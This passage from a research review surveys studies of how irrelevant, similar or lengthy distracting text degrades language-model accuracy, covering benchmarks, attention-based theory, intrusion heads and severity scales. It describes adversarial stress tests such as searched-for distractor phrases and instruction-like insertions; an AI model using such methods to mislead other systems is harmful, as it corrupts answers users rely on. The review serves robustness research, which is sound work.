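| The same sentence pattern for other characters | 88.9 | 96.7 |
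| The same sentence pattern for characters with the same surname | 100.0 | 98.3 |

*Accuracy in %.*

The third row is weak evidence that a shared sentence pattern does harm. Claude's drop consists of four wrong answers out of 36. The researchers' 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 22.2 points, but an exact McNemar test on four losses and no gains gives *p* = 0.125. More than a third of the calls to Claude also failed for technical reasons, and a model may have learned about the castles from the books during training. Records with the same surname, which were the most similar, did less harm than the others with the same pattern, but that difference could also be due to chance.

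Similarity made a much larger difference in some of the earlier tests. In GSM-IC, sentences on the same topic lowered scores by 18 points more than off-topic ones did. In QMFOL, irrelevant rules lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 points, while filler of the same length lowered it by 1. The gap was only 1 or 2 points in MUDDLE, where models looked up facts in long documents. This may be because a model solving a maths or logic problem has to decide whether a number or rule belongs in the solution, while in a lookup task a name or label often identifies the right fact. The models differ too much between these studies to confirm this.

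### Length

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) put padding between the facts needed for a problem and the question. The padding was either essays, blank space, or tokens masked so that the model could not attend to them. With masked padding, the model could attend to exactly the same words as in the short version, but the facts and the question were up to 30,000 positions apart.

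| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, blank space | Gemini 2.0, blank space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 | 68.3 → 65.2 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

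*Accuracy in %, without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it.*

The two small models did worse on every task even though nothing competed with the evidence. They could still retrieve it. In a separate check, Llama reproduced the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions padded to 30,000 tokens. Blank space also lowered their scores when it came before the evidence, leaving the evidence next to the question. Du and colleagues link the drop to training, in which some positions appear less often than others. Masking may exaggerate the effect, because a gap of 30,000 masked tokens is an unusual input. On the programming task, masking lowered Llama's score by 50 points, compared with about 19 for visible blank space.

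Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*. They put up to 64,000 tokens of shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein* before difficult science questions, and most models' scores barely changed. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which lost about 10%, though its results varied widely between runs. All six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the study by Du and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points on any task when given 30,000 tokens of blank space, but a Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice exam. That model's published results for two other tasks are identical at every length, so some of its figures may be wrong. Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement, but the Claude result does not fit a simple division between small open models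 and commercial ones.

The content of the earlier text mattered more than its length. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.3% when 4,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations came before the question, and it was no lower with 64,000 tokens (45.8%).

The largest drops came when other exam questions filled the space and the instructions appeared only at the top. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 47.6% to 34.0% after 64,000 tokens of science questions, and to 12.8% after questions on subjects such as law and history. Hankache and colleagues found that the main problem was answers in the wrong format, which the scoring program couldn't read, so the gap between these scores isn't good evidence that dissimilar text does more harm. When they repeated the instructions just before the final question, the model scored 47.5% after the science questions and 43.8% after the others.

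Some strong models may lose accuracy only when a large amount of text is added. Ghaffari and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 questions that each required two passages, adding other passages until the input reached a set length. Accuracy was 66% at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. They then used a simple keyword search to keep only 16 passages. At the longest setting, the search kept all the evidence for 79 questions, and accuracy on those rose from 59.5% to 70.9%. Over all 100 questions, accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%, because the search had discarded necessary evidence for the other 21. Adding passages increased both the length of the input and the number of competing passages, so this result cannot separate their effects.

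Kukreja and colleagues put 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text before simple factual questions. The loss of support for the correct answer levelled off at about 50 tokens. Most tests in the earlier sections add only a phrase or a sentence, so the effects of long inputs can't explain the drops in performance. Length could contribute to NoisyBench's results, since most of its distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens.

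### Selection

Kukreja and colleagues normally used the most damaging distractor sentence for each question, so their main measurements describe unusually harmful sentences. To test the effect of this choice, they repeated the analysis with a random sentence, with the sentence of median damage, and with one fixed sentence for every question. As expected, the damage was larger when the method favoured more harmful sentences, but they do not report by how much. The same parts of the model were involved under all four methods.

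The 12-point gap between AddSent and AddOneSent is still the best measure of the size of selection's effect. Selection can also change which distractors look most harmful. This happened with AddAny's gibberish, which hurt the system used to choose it more than any other, and probably with AdvGLUE's short strings.

### Repetition

A distractor that is the same for every item might be easy to ignore if a model has learned it in training, as the BiLSTM did when retrained on StressTest's phrase. Repeating the same sentence 1,000 times within a test should not make it easier to ignore, because a model normally answers each item separately and learns nothing from one to the next. The fixed-sentence check by Kukreja and colleagues fits this, since the sentence still produced the same pattern inside the models.

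Publishing a distracting phrase could make it less distracting to later models that train on it, but GPT-4 still lost 31 points on a set of tautologies that included one published about six years earlier. No study seems to have isolated this effect in a current model. A study could compare a model's drop on a well-known phrase with its drop on newly written tautologies of the same length and form. A smaller drop on the well-known phrase would be evidence that the model had learned it.

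### How text could compete for attention

The usual explanation for the effect of similarity involves attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token that receives more weight leaves less for the others. Ghaffari and colleagues use a simplified version in which the evidence has score *S* and the distractors have scores *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ. The evidence then gets the weight

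*α* = exp(*S*) ÷ (exp(*S*) + exp(*Z*₁) + … + exp(*Z*ₙ)),

leaving out a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ.

Suppose the evidence scores 5 and each of 50 unrelated sentences scores 0. Since exp(5) ≈ 148 and exp(0) = 1, the evidence gets 148 ÷ 198, or 75% of the weight. Now replace one unrelated sentence with one that matches the question as well as the evidence does and also scores 5. The new sentence gets as much weight as 148 unrelated ones would, and the evidence's share falls to 148 ÷ 345, or 43%.

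The researchers also prove a limit on accuracy. They assume that the distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and that the model does no better than a base rate *a*₀ when the evidence's weight is too low. Then

accuracy ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) × Φ(*b*/*σ*)ⁿ,

where *b* is the score at which a single distractor takes too much weight, and Φ(*b*/*σ*) is the chance that a given distractor stays below it. If that chance is 99.9%, then 100 distractors all stay below the limit 90% of the time, but 1,000 do so only 37% of the time. To keep accuracy high, the evidence's lead has to grow roughly in line with √(2 log *n*). This is slow growth, from about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors to 4.3 for 10,000.

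Measurements inside Llama 3 8B roughly matched that growth. With 20, 50 and 100 filler sentences, the strongest attention to a filler sentence averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 on a standardised scale, compared with predictions of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. But the scores did not follow a normal distribution, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. The evidence linking this attention to mistakes is weaker still, since all 30 answers in the matching experiment on Gemma 3 4B were correct, however many filler sentences there were.

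Ghaffari and colleagues respond that *n* should count only the distractors whose scores are close to the evidence's, but they never measure that number separately. Until someone does, the theory can fit nearly any result, because text that did no harm can be left out of the count.

### What changes inside a model

Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause of the damage in five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns its own attention weights. The researchers ranked the heads by combining how strongly each head attended to an irrelevant sentence with how much the head's support for the correct answer fell when that sentence was present. They call the top-ranked ones intrusion heads.

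When an irrelevant sentence was added before the question, these heads moved between 9% and 25% of their attention to that sentence, depending on the model, and began to promote words from it. Promoting a word such as "computers" doesn't necessarily reduce support for the correct answer, "Berlin", so the researchers split each head's output into the part that came from the added sentence and the part that came from everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' combined support for the correct answer fell by 2.95 units, and only 0.04 of that came directly from the added sentence. Nearly all the rest came from the question itself contributing less.

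This is what competition for a fixed amount of weight would produce. The finding here is the source of the fall in support, since the researchers chose heads that showed the fall. The size of the effect also varied. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same heads' support fell by only 0.06. In Qwen2.5 7B, short irrelevant text raised the overall score of the correct answer by about 0.5 on average.

The researchers then blocked about ten intrusion heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of the heads, from attending to the context. They report that this recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. On GSM-IC, for example, Llama scored 64% without distractors, 47% with them, and 59% after the heads were blocked. The 57% may be slightly high, because the main table gives a recovery of 63% on one task where an appendix gives 45%, which would lower the average to 52%.

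The intrusion heads were mostly different from the heads that read useful evidence, so blocking them did little harm when the context contained the answer. But someone still has to specify which tokens are context, and the method does not determine whether those tokens are relevant.

These findings only partly explain why similar text does more harm. The researchers chose which heads to block using unrelated sentences, but blocking them also helped with the on-topic quantities in GSM-DC, so both kinds of distractor seem to act partly through the same heads. Irrelevant text lowered support for the correct answer whether its topic was close to the question or far from it, but the paper gives no figures for comparing the two cases. In one example, the sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, while the single random word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2.

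*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured the difference between a model's internal states just before true and false answers, then added context. Relevant context generally changed that difference more than random or irrelevant text did. Relevance therefore affects the models' internal states, but the relevant text in this study was real evidence, not a hard negative.

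### The case that perturbations are just noise

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, doubt that the type of perturbation matters much. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two or four solved examples, two settings for output randomness, and three noise conditions. The noise conditions were no noise, replacing spaces with another character such as a tab, and adding a random 70-character string at both ends. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

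Across the model and dataset pairs, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On film reviews, models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of items. The kind of change explained very little of the variation in scores, so the researchers describe perturbations as "arbitrary noise" and suggest that robustness will improve by itself as models master a task. They also found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness in an existing benchmark of questions about tables.

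Part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency follows from the definitions, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers account for this with a baseline that assumes the model has the same independent chance of answering each version correctly. On film reviews, the baseline gives 33% to 54% consistency, well below the measured figures. But errors are not independent, because some questions are harder than others. A model that always missed the same three reviews out of 100 would score 97% and be perfectly consistent, so high consistency does not by itself show that a model has mastered the task.

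Consistent wrong answers also count as robust. In the table benchmark, which uses a different measure of robustness, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4% on a set of financial questions but had the highest robustness of the 14 models listed, at 63%. Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. On yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of gpt-oss had accuracy within a point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

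The claim that different changes have similar effects depends on an analysis of variance in which the largest effect was 0.005, or 0.5% of the variation. Even a difference of several points between conditions can be that small a share, because most of the variation in right-or-wrong marks comes from differences between questions. This effect came from a factor that appears to cover the random strings and replaced spaces, on a dataset where models averaged 73%. The total variance there is about 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, and 0.5% of that is 0.00099. The square root is 0.031, so the average scores under the different noise conditions had a standard deviation of about 3 points. One condition scoring 7 points below the others would produce a spread of that size. On film reviews, the same factor made almost no difference.

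Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light changes that preserve meaning, and they left out closed models because of cost. They say that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, changes in meaning or the use of tools. They also didn't test realistic distractors, since none of the 24 versions added an irrelevant fact that a model could mistake for part of the task. Such a fact might still fit their definition, because it leaves the question's meaning unchanged.

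When other researchers did add such facts, high accuracy on clean problems did not reliably predict robustness, as GPT-4o's result on GSM-NoOp and Qwen3.5-27B's on QMFOL show. The strongest models lost little accuracy on QMFOL, so robustness may come with mastery, but a high score on clean problems is not enough to show that a model has achieved mastery.

### Grading perturbations by severity

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how hard the distractors were. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) proposes a five-level severity scale. A language model altered the 100 maths problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, including paraphrase, typos, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 candidates. Six kinds of alteration preserve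 the answer, while the seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the correct response is to say so.

For most kinds of change, the level depends on how much of the text differs from the original:

severity = 1 − 2*M*/*T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two versions. Each test gets the level it actually reaches, not the one requested from the model that wrote it. Golsefid then reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the original problems.

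| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typos and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Longer, non-essential context | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

*Collapse point. A dash means that the model never fell below the threshold.*

Separate scores for each type of distraction are more useful than one overall score, because they show that GPT-4o-mini has trouble with irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini, which is weaker on the original problems, has trouble with typos. The overall curve is harder to interpret. All four models' scores drop sharply at level 5, but that level includes unanswerable questions with impossible premises, which the models mostly failed to point out.

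For irrelevant sentences, the severity score mainly measures length. If the two example sentences from GSM-IC were added to a 200-character problem, the one about Maria's distance from the library would score about 0.10 and the one about Jeanne's brother spending 6 tickets about 0.12. But the second sentence is on the problem's topic, mentions someone connected with Jeanne and contains a number similar to those in the problem, all of which lowered accuracy in GSM-IC. GPT-4o-mini's collapse at the lowest severity level also suggests that a small addition can sharply reduce accuracy.

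A better scale for distractors would measure how easily a model mistakes them for relevant material. Amiraz and colleagues' distraction score comes close for questions with retrieved text, since it is based on whether a model tries to answer from an irrelevant passage. To avoid selection effects, testers could set the levels with one group of models and measure accuracy with another. They would also need people to check the hardest level, where a sentence meant to be irrelevant is most likely to change the correct answer. Golsefid's checks rely partly on language models, and the paper recommends validating a sample against human judgements.

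### The main tests compared

GSM-DC and QMFOL are the only tests in the table that use closely related distractors and have answers that a program guarantees or checks. Neither selects distractors by their effect on a model.

| Test | Similarity to the material that matters | Selected because a model failed? | Length of the added text | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | High: repeats most of the question's words | Yes, worst of up to five | One sentence | Crowd workers |
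| AddOneSent | High: same sentences as AddSent | No | One sentence | Crowd workers |
| StressTest, distraction tests | Low: a tautology | No | 4 to 20 words | Three annotators, for two of the three tests |
| CheckList, link test | None: a random string | No | One link or user name | None reported |
| AdvGLUE, distraction items | Low or none | Apparently yes, item by item | A phrase or a link | None: assumed valid |
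| PromptRobust, the two strings | Low or none | Apparently yes, for a whole dataset | 4 to 20 words, or ten characters | None for these strings |
| GSM-IC | Varied on purpose | No, but a model had solved each original problem | One sentence | By design |
| GSM-NoOp | High: often part of the quantity asked about | None reported | One clause or sentence | No human scores |
| GSM-DC | High: same kinds of quantity | No | 1 to 15 extra quantities | Guaranteed by the program |
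| CatAttack | Low, apart from one wrong hint | Yes, phrases found by a search | One sentence | People checked the search results |
| QMFOL | High: shares properties with the needed rules | No | About 600 tokens for 20 rules | Theorem prover, and 50 problems read by people |
| MUDDLE | Varied on purpose | None reported | Two or four documents of 10 to 40 pages | By design: documents without the answer |
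| NoisyBench | From random to high | No | Mostly over 12,000 tokens | A language model |
| DistractionIF | High: resembles an instruction | No | Three short instructions in a document | Researchers, by hand |
| Edited Wikipedia passages | Varies with the edit | No in the main test, yes in two harder ones | Varies with the edit | Text search, and people for 210 pairs |
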